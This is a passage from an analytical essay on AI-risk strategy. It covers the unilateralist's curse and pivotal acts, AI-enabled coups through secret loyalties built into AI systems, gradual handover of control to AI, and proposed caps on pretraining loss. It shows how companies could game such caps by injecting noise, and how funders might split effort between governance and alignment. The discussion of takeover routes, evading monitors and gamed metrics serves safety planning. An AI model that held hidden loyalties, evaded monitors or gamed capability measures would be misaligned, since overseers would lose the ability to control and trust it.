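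Requiring a second actor to agree removes three quarters of the risk of a bad act and barely lowers the chance that a good one goes ahead, while requiring unanimity would block a good act about three times in four. Someone who fears that a single reckless company will "save the world" therefore doesn't have to demand the consent of all humanity. But agreement takes time. If four of the six actors needed two years to agree, and the median wait for an intelligence explosion was three years, the chance of the good act happening in time would fall from 90% to about 57%.

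Real actors don't make independent mistakes, so requiring four or all six to agree would prevent fewer harmful acts than the table suggests. AI companies hire from the same small group of people, who read the same papers. If all six always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful act would be 10% whichever rule they used. A second opinion is worth most when it comes from someone with a different background and different interests, such as a government's own scientists.

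Sharing evidence also helps, but only partly. If it cut each actor's chance of error from 10% to 3%, and the errors stayed independent, there would still be a 17% chance that at least one actor acted wrongly. Bostrom and his colleagues therefore recommend some deference as well as discussion. An actor who finds that most well-informed peers would not take a step should give that considerable weight, even if its own reasoning still seems right.

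A ten-person organisation can't carry out a pivotal act such as melting all GPUs, but it faces a smaller version of the same choice. Suppose its staff discover a way to get a public model to help people make a weapon. Publishing the method might alarm legislators, but it might also teach a terrorist. Other groups may have made the same discovery and kept quiet for good reasons, so the staff should consult a few of those groups before publishing.

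### The power to stop rivals and the power to seize a state

Another commenter argued that the team carrying out the GPU plan would need to be able to defeat every army to stop governments from rebuilding the chip factories. The team would then have to govern, or control whoever governed. The commenter doubted that this was easier than persuading governments.

The abilities needed to stop every rival are close to those needed to take over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person, so nobody would be left to refuse an order. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that a government later used. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems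 for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves until they were strong enough to take over.

Outsiders would struggle to tell a group preparing one of these coups from a group preparing to save the world. The members might not know either, since people who gain that much power can change their minds about giving it up. This strengthens Critch's prediction that rivals and governments would react with fear. The same problem applies to a government, because a president who alone controlled a worldwide shutdown system could switch off an opponent's computers as easily as a dangerous AI.

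Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for secret loyalties, and access to frontier systems for several independent parties. The unilateralist's curse seems to count against the last recommendation, because the more parties have a dangerous ability, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it. This problem mostly disappears if the parties share the systems they need to monitor each other, while any destructive system requires at least two of them to operate it. That requirement would make Critch's emergency shutdown much less frightening.

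### The dispute over handing control to AI

If no company or government can be trusted with that much power, someone might propose giving it to an aligned AI. This became a public argument on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's top AI executive, rejected transferring control of society to AI, and Sam Altman had called earlier that month for people to keep authority over the future.

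Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to attribute this view to him. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints most of his statement. People have defended autocracy for millennia by arguing that it decides faster or better than democracy. Amodei doubts that it does, but thinks it would be wrong to give up self-government even if it did, and he applies the same reasoning to rule by AI. He often favours letting AI drive a car or design a drug, which he considers a separate matter. He would limit the use of AI to build new AI without meaningful human supervision.

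The evidence against Anthropic is fairly thin. Axios relied mostly on unnamed sources, and its written example was an old slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). Some sources described a belief that AI will take over human decisions, which is different from wanting it to. The blogger Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements.

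Amodei accused his rivals in turn of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mowshowitz thinks the problem is general. Apart from not building superintelligent systems, every plan he knows of for keeping people in charge of them is either unstable or worse than handing control to the systems. The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers perhaps the most serious alternative. He proposes using aligned AI systems to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But his plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

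Handing control to AI systems also wouldn't require anyone to decide to do it. If AI systems do the research and people approve results they can't understand, control gradually passes to the systems even if everyone involved opposes it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of their research they have automated. These reports would at least let outsiders see the handover happening.

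### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to Critch's pivotal process. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains their worry that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it far surpassed what people can understand. Companies would agree on limits and raise them as safety techniques and people's own abilities improved. Before a model crossed a limit, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. Since every company would follow the same standards, none would fall behind for being careful, which would answer Bensinger's worry about extra steps.

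They chose perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the measure. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Jakub Pachocki had suggested in his post for OpenAI that developers should not pass the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

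Neither proposal gives a number for the limit. If it were set at 0.70, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, developers would have little time to prepare. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

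### What a cap on loss would miss

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main one is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

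| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses advances outside pretraining, and he wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan's figures are therefore stronger evidence against a cap on loss alone than against the whole proposal.

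Another worry is that companies would respond to a cap by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be valuable. If it stretched the median wait for an intelligence explosion from three years to six, a two-year effort's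 chance of finishing before the explosion would rise from 63% to 79%.

### The incentive to game the number

A company that wants to appear to comply with a limit on loss has to make its model look worse, which is much easier than making a bad model look good. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a deliberately silly example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is.

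A company could raise its model's reported loss less conspicuously by adding random noise to the predictions. If it replaced a tenth of each prediction with noise, the probability of the correct next piece of text would fall by up to a tenth, and the loss would rise by up to −ln 0.9, or 0.105. The company could then report a loss of about 0.86 for a model whose true loss was 0.76, and remove the noise whenever it liked. Kaplan also thinks this sort of gaming would cost almost nothing.

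An auditor who could read the training code would catch both tricks. Some cases would be harder, because a company can have honest reasons to change how its model splits up text or what the model learns to predict, and either change can alter the number. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want auditors to inspect the algorithms and training data and try to bring out abilities a company has hidden.

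The group also worries that researchers under a cap would keep finding better training methods that their companies would not yet use. A company could apply them all at once if the cap ended or it broke the cap, and might return to something near the old trend. Thieves could steal the methods in the meantime. The group would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well. It still thinks the simple cap would do good, because even a temporary delay gives people time, and companies could add to a standard once they had one.

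Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Adding them would cover more of what matters, but companies could game these too, for example by postponing the last round of training until after the test. The third measurement is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion and probably the hardest to make, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows.

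### Who would enforce the limits

Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce their limits and what part governments would play. They were more definite in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where they and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, argued that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. This agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The present US government rejects central international control of AI, which may explain why the idea has disappeared.

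For now Altman connects the proposal to the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to set safety standards, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Voluntary limits look fragile by the unilateralist's arithmetic, because one company can end them. If each of six companies had an independent 10% chance of abandoning the limits each year, there would be a 53% chance that all six still observed them after one year and a 28% chance after two. Once one had left, the others would have less reason to stay.

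In an essay published hours before OpenAI's proposal, Amodei argued that only a law could get every company to comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. A company can slow itself down without anyone's permission. The unilateralist's curse is a much smaller worry here because Anthropic bears most of the harm if it is mistaken, though a rival can use those six weeks to catch up.

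Any enforcer would first need figures it could check. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and each company's numbers are on a different scale. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test data. Kaplan proposes auditors who work inside the companies and verify results on models that outsiders can't use. Both proposals could begin within months without a new law, but an auditor without legal powers could only report a violation.

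Even an American law would leave out China. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need, and no one had a clear answer. Evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators kept saying that China was catching up. Qian thinks anxiety is more of an obstacle than capability. If that is right, widening the lead through export controls won't by itself make American officials willing to accept limits. Companies or legislators drafting an agreement could specify in advance how small the lead must become, and on which tests, before any party may withdraw.

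## Dividing limited effort between the two routes

How to divide money and staff depends on whether success on one route would be enough, which many plans leave unstated. If a lasting worldwide halt would keep people safe without alignment, and aligned AI would keep them safe without a halt, then success on either route is enough. But if alignment methods help only when a law makes every company use them, both routes must succeed.

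### A small model

Let p_I be the chance that the institutional route succeeds and p_T the chance that the technical route succeeds, and assume for now that the two outcomes are independent.

- If either route suffices, the outcome is bad only when both fail, so the chance of a good outcome is 1 − (1 − p_I)(1 − p_T). A small gain in p_I matters only where the technical route fails, so it is worth (1 − p_T) times its size.
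- If both are necessary, the chance of a good outcome is p_I × p_T. The same gain matters only where the technical route succeeds, so it is worth p_T times its size.

For a gain in p_T, exchange the letters.

Suppose p_I is 0.2 and p_T is 0.4, and an organisation can take on only one of two projects. A campaign for a law would add 1 percentage point to p_I and has a 50% chance of finishing before an intelligence explosion. A research project would add 0.8 percentage points to p_T and has a 75% chance of finishing in time. If the risk of an intelligence explosion is constant over time and the median wait is three years, these chances correspond to lead times of three years for the campaign and about 15 months for the research project.

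| Option | If either route suffices | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| A, the campaign | 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 points | 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 points |
| B, the research | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48 points | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.12 points |

Which route is more worth improving depends on whether one is enough or both are needed, even if the projects themselves stay the same. If either route is enough, a gain is worth more on the more promising one, because the other will probably fail. A gain is worth more on the weaker route if both are needed, because that route limits the overall chance of success.

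All of these inputs are invented. A gain of one percentage point would be an enormous achievement for ten people, who might more realistically hope for a hundredth of a point. Dividing both gains by a hundred would not change the comparison.

### Where the advice changes

Nobody knows the inputs, so it is useful to vary option A's chance of finishing in time, holding everything else fixed, to see when the choice changes. Below 30%, the research is better whether or not both routes are necessary. Above 80%, the campaign is better either way. Between those figures, the choice depends on whether both routes are necessary. With a three-year median, an 80% chance corresponds to a lead time of just under a year, and a 30% chance to a little over five years. A campaign for a voluntary accord could easily take less than a year, but it would probably add much less than a point.

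Changing the median wait affects both projects but often doesn't change which is better. If either route suffices, the research is better even with unlimited time, by 0.64 points to 0.60. If both are necessary, the campaign is better unless the median is below about 16 months. Someone who expects the explosion in three years and someone who expects it in thirteen would therefore choose the same project if they agreed about whether one success is enough, so they would do better to discuss that before timing.

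A donor who is unsure whether both routes are necessary can estimate the probability that they are. With these inputs, the campaign is the better choice only if that probability is at least 69%.

Pessimism about alignment can strengthen or weaken the case for the campaign. Cutting p_T from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the campaign's value from 0.30 to 0.45 points if either route suffices, but lowers it from 0.20 to 0.05 points if both are necessary. So the belief that alignment is nearly hopeless, which helped move MIRI towards policy, supports that move only for people who think governments could keep everyone safe without alignment or give researchers enough time to achieve it.

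### Buying time

That last possibility breaks the assumption that the routes are independent. Many people in the field think governance can only buy time, because no halt will last for ever and the final solution has to be technical. Suppose alignment has a 40% chance of success without extra time and a 70% chance with it. Each point added to p_I then raises the chance of success by 0.3 points, so the campaign is worth 0.15 points. The research is worth 0.60 points, four times as much, because a gain in alignment counts whether or not governments act.

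People who hold this view don't usually conclude that all the money should go to research, and rightly so, because returns diminish as the first researchers take the most promising ideas. If the same money added 0.2 points to p_T instead of 0.8, the two projects would be equally valuable. A donor who thinks researchers are stuck, and would benefit more from extra time than from extra colleagues, should fund the campaign.

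Others favour technical work because they think it is easier to solve a technical problem than to change a social equilibrium. A small team can find an idea that everyone else has missed, but it would have to change the incentives of many powerful people at once to end a race in which each company and country gains by continuing. They therefore advise turning social problems into technical ones wherever possible, which seems right for some problems. For example, a reliable way to detect hidden training runs might let two governments sign an agreement that neither would otherwise trust. But companies still have to adopt a technical idea after someone finds it.

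A third argument, common since early 2025, is that short timelines have made much of the older governance work obsolete. Many of the plans assumed several more years, a US administration willing to regulate, and a comfortable American lead over China. A plan that needs all three is now unlikely to succeed. However, this argument applies to any plan that is slow or relies on fragile assumptions, including an alignment agenda that needs five years. Governance work can also move faster than that, as New York's RAISE Act did when it went from a bill to nearly taking effect in less than two years.

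### Trading technical ability for political ability

A realistic plan needs some technical ability and some political ability, because nobody is close to having enough of either to do without the other. A group with less of one needs more of the other. At the extremes, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence alone in a basement would not need anyone's permission or help, and a ruler whom the whole world obeyed could stop dangerous AI without understanding how it works.

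This can help a team design a project as well as choose one. For example, engineers who make a safety method cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily could save campaigners years of work on a law to require it. Conversely, a government that could enforce a long halt would let researchers use slow, careful methods that a company in a race would never accept.

The trade-off also affects the choice of AI system, since a weaker and safer system leaves more for people to achieve by persuasion. A plan that relies on a weak AI and a small political effort probably won't achieve everything it needs to.

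### Spending now or later

A donor also has to decide when to spend. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a danger decades ahead may pick the wrong danger, or the wrong part of it, or do something that others would have done anyway. But correcting a mistaken strategy helps more the sooner it happens, skills and influence last, and some research has to proceed in stages. An early hour spent recruiting could also produce a hundred hours of work later.

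Ord concluded in 2014 that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting a direction and building resources, and leave most of the research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that such research was then worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. But he relied on a survey whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050. That decade is over, and if the median forecast is now three years away, his reasoning mostly favours direct work, because researchers can now study systems much like the ones they fear and a new movement would have little time to grow.

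The constant-risk formula gives a rough test of whether saving is worthwhile. With a three-year median, there is about a 21% chance each year that the explosion starts, so resources held back for a year must grow by 26% to break even. The required growth falls to 11% with a median of six and a half years, and to about 5.5% with thirteen. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year, according to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). If saved resources grew at those rates, saving would break even at a median of roughly three to seven years. This test understates the value of saving because it treats anything unspent when the explosion starts as wasted, when some of it could pay for work during the explosion.

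Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much fuller model. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Influence includes personal connections at AI companies as well as policy, so it is broader than the institutional route. The stock of research *R* and the stock of influence *I* combine into what they call preparedness:

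*S* = (γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little when a funder is far behind, a great deal in the middle, and little again once success is nearly certain. A program searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success.

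The inputs are guesses. Doubling a year's spending on research makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast, and the figure for influence is 1.15. Influence has a half-life of 2.8 years, partly because the companies where the funder has contacts may fall behind, while research loses about 3% of its value a year. Over three years, influence therefore loses about half its value and research loses less than a tenth. This is a reason to buy influence shortly before it is needed, but influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Cook and Corlouer guess that a dollar spent on influence in 2022 bought only 60% as much as in 2015.

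They found that the funder should usually spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year during the 2020s, when the community was spending at most 3%. The rate was highest for a funder who thought the problem was hard and expected AGI by about 2030. Research and influence each got roughly half the money, but the split depended on ρ, much as the small model's result depends on whether one route is enough. When research and influence were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper. When they were very poor substitutes, the funder had to buy influence quickly because it had less influence than research.

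Several problems make the exact percentages unreliable. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admits to thinking about some of them for only five minutes. Cook and Corlouer put the community's wealth at $32.3 billion, but $17 billion of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. The most serious problem for the split between routes is that spending cannot delay AGI in the model. Many institutional campaigns aim to delay it, so the equal split may undervalue them, though Cook and Corlouer doubted that anyone could delay an early AGI by much.

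The model is more useful for comparing forecasting mistakes, and in it, overestimating the time left is worse than underestimating it. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compared a forecast of early AGI with a middling one. A funder that had been nearly certain of the middling forecast and switched to the early one gained 40% by changing its spending to match. A funder that made the opposite correction gained 20%.

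### Preparing for an early or a late explosion

People with the same forecast can still prepare for different dates, because one person's work might achieve more if the explosion came soon and another's if it came late. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks most people should concentrate on an early explosion. In a reply to a post by Ord earlier this year, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thinks that if the explosion comes early, few other people will have prepared, and today's companies and methods will still be the ones that matter. He also thinks early explosions are more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce, and that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if the explosion comes later.

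In their Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill also consider how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, a question others had neglected. They compare full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. They roughly estimate that the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden intelligence explosion makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Their estimate is lower for 2045 than for 2035 because they expect authoritarian governments to have more control by then.

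Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet this condition. Donors probably don't, because a sudden increase in funding can't train new researchers within a year. Forethought concedes that the same exercise on a different day could have put 2027 first, so the distinction between people and money is more useful than the percentages.

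Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs similar arguments and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks the event has a 30% chance of happening. With a three-year median and constant risk, that is about the middle of 2028. He suggests that people specialise, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts planning for very early dates and school pupils for late ones. He thinks work on US government policy is useful for almost any date, and work on Chinese domestic policy for later ones. He also notes that a team prepared for an early explosion can usually change its plans if none comes, but nobody can build a community quickly at the end.

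*Broad Timelines* (2026), the Ord post that Greenblatt was answering, defends slower projects. Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range from three years to a hundred. A book takes about five years to have its full effect, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. With a three-year median for the intelligence explosion, the same book would have only a 31% chance of having its full effect in time. The estimates differ partly because Ord is forecasting a different event and partly because he wrote before most of this year's evidence appeared. But Ord is still right that a slow project can be worth starting even after heavily discounting it for the risk of finishing too late, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

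### How far to split

A team of ten can split its effort between projects. If returns diminish, the first few people on a project achieve more than the last few. Suppose the value of each project rises with the square root of the number of people on it, and a full team of ten would achieve the values in the first table.

| Staff on A and on B | If either route suffices | If both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
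| 10 and 0 | 0.30 points | 0.20 points |
| 7 and 3 | 0.51 points | 0.23 points |
| 5 and 5 | 0.55 points | 0.23 points |
| 3 and 7 | 0.57 points | 0.21 points |
| 0 and 10 | 0.48 points | 0.12 points |

An even split comes within about 3% of the best possible result in both cases, while putting everyone on the wrong project loses almost half of it. This is a strong argument for a donor to fund both routes if they don't know whether both are necessary.

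The argument for splitting effort is weaker for a single small organisation. A campaign that needs seven people to function achieves very little with five, and the square root doesn't capture that. Work on one route can also reduce a group's credibility on the other. It often makes sense for the field to split its effort and for each small group to specialise in whatever the field lacks.

### A procedure for ten people

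An organisation could work through the decision in an afternoon, and repeat it every few months.

1. **List options that someone could start on Monday.** "Work on governance" is too vague to compare with anything. "Draft a version of the accord that gives auditors a deadline" is specific enough. The list should include at least two options from each route.
2. **Estimate each lead time up to the effect.** Publication is not the end. A paper finished in June may reach a minister in October and change a rule the following year. Past cases are a better guide than hope, and they should include the failed attempts that came before a success.
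3. **Apply the model twice**, once as if either route sufficed and once as if both were necessary. Each gain also has to be multiplied by the chance that the project works at all. An option that ranks high both times should come first.
4. **Correct for personal fit and neglect.** In the worked example, a team that is 1.7 times as good at one kind of work as the estimate assumed can overturn the result, and real differences between people are often larger. If there is an even chance that another group will do the same thing in time, the value halves.
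5. **Keep a reserve** for the weeks after an incident.
6. **Write down which events would change the split**, and in which direction, before any of them happens.

Neglect is hard to judge because it depends partly on which work is fashionable. Greenblatt worries that too few people lobby on AI policy because the work seems low-status. He points to the groups that got a proposed moratorium on state AI laws removed despite heavy spending by companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon.

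Cook and Corlouer's model gives some support for the reserve. It can include a "fire alarm" from which the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. With six months' warning and a tenth of its money available to spend, the funder did 36% better than with no alarm. With a year's warning and a fifth of its money, it did 56% better. Real incidents are far more ambiguous, so these figures are probably too high. For an organisation with three years of funding, a tenth would pay for between three and four months of work at full strength. Part of the reserve should be uncommitted staff time, because nobody can hire an expert in legislative drafting in a week. The reserve should also have an expiry date, after which the organisation spends it on its best ordinary project.

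The list of events might look like this at the end of 2026:

| Event | Change to the split |
|---|---|
| The White House task force recommends legal powers to check companies' compliance | Move people to drafting and to helping the agency prepare |
| Companies miss the accord's deadlines and nothing happens | Stop work that relies on voluntary promises |
| OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours | Start nothing with a lead time over a year |
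| Leading companies adopt models with no readable reasoning | End research that depends on reading it |
| A large new funder enters one route | Move some effort to the other |
| AI's share of research stops growing during 2027 | Restart slower projects, such as training new people |

The 80% is arbitrary, but choosing a figure beforehand makes it harder to explain the evidence away afterwards.

### Common errors

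Organisations often count meetings, reports and downloads as influence. These are easy to total and funders like to see them, but they don't show that anyone acted differently. Organisations would do better to record which official changed a clause or which company adopted a test, and why they probably wouldn't have done so anyway. Supporting work such as policy research needs particular care, because it helps mostly through the people who use it to persuade officials. If only two people are doing that, a tenth report adds very little.

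People in a hurry are also tempted to act without the consent of those affected. Suppose option A's team could raise its chance of finishing in time from 50% to 90% by publishing a company's confidential test results without permission. Doing so carries a 10% chance of a backlash in which companies stop sharing results with anyone, which lowers p_I by 5 points. The expected gain in p_I falls from 0.5 points to 0.4, so the faster plan is worse. People in a hurry are also the most likely to underestimate the backlash, which is a small-scale case of the unilateralist's curse. Disclosure may be right in some emergencies, but a short deadline alone doesn't make a situation an emergency.

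Planners can just as easily bet everything on one forecast by accident. In a distribution that Ord quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term and 37% for later. An organisation that planned only for the next term, because it is more likely than the current one, would be planning for something that Kokotajlo thinks probably won't happen. A single compromise date can also mislead. A donor who gives equal weight to forecasts with medians of 1.7 and 13 years should give a five-year project a 45% chance of finishing in time. With a single median of three years, the donor would estimate 31% and might reject a good project.

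Finally, in a pivotal process of the kind described in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, thirty groups that each added one percentage point to p_I would raise it from 20% to 50%, even though none of them would have saved the world alone. People who think in terms of pivotal acts sometimes dismiss anything smaller than one, which would rule out both options in the worked example.
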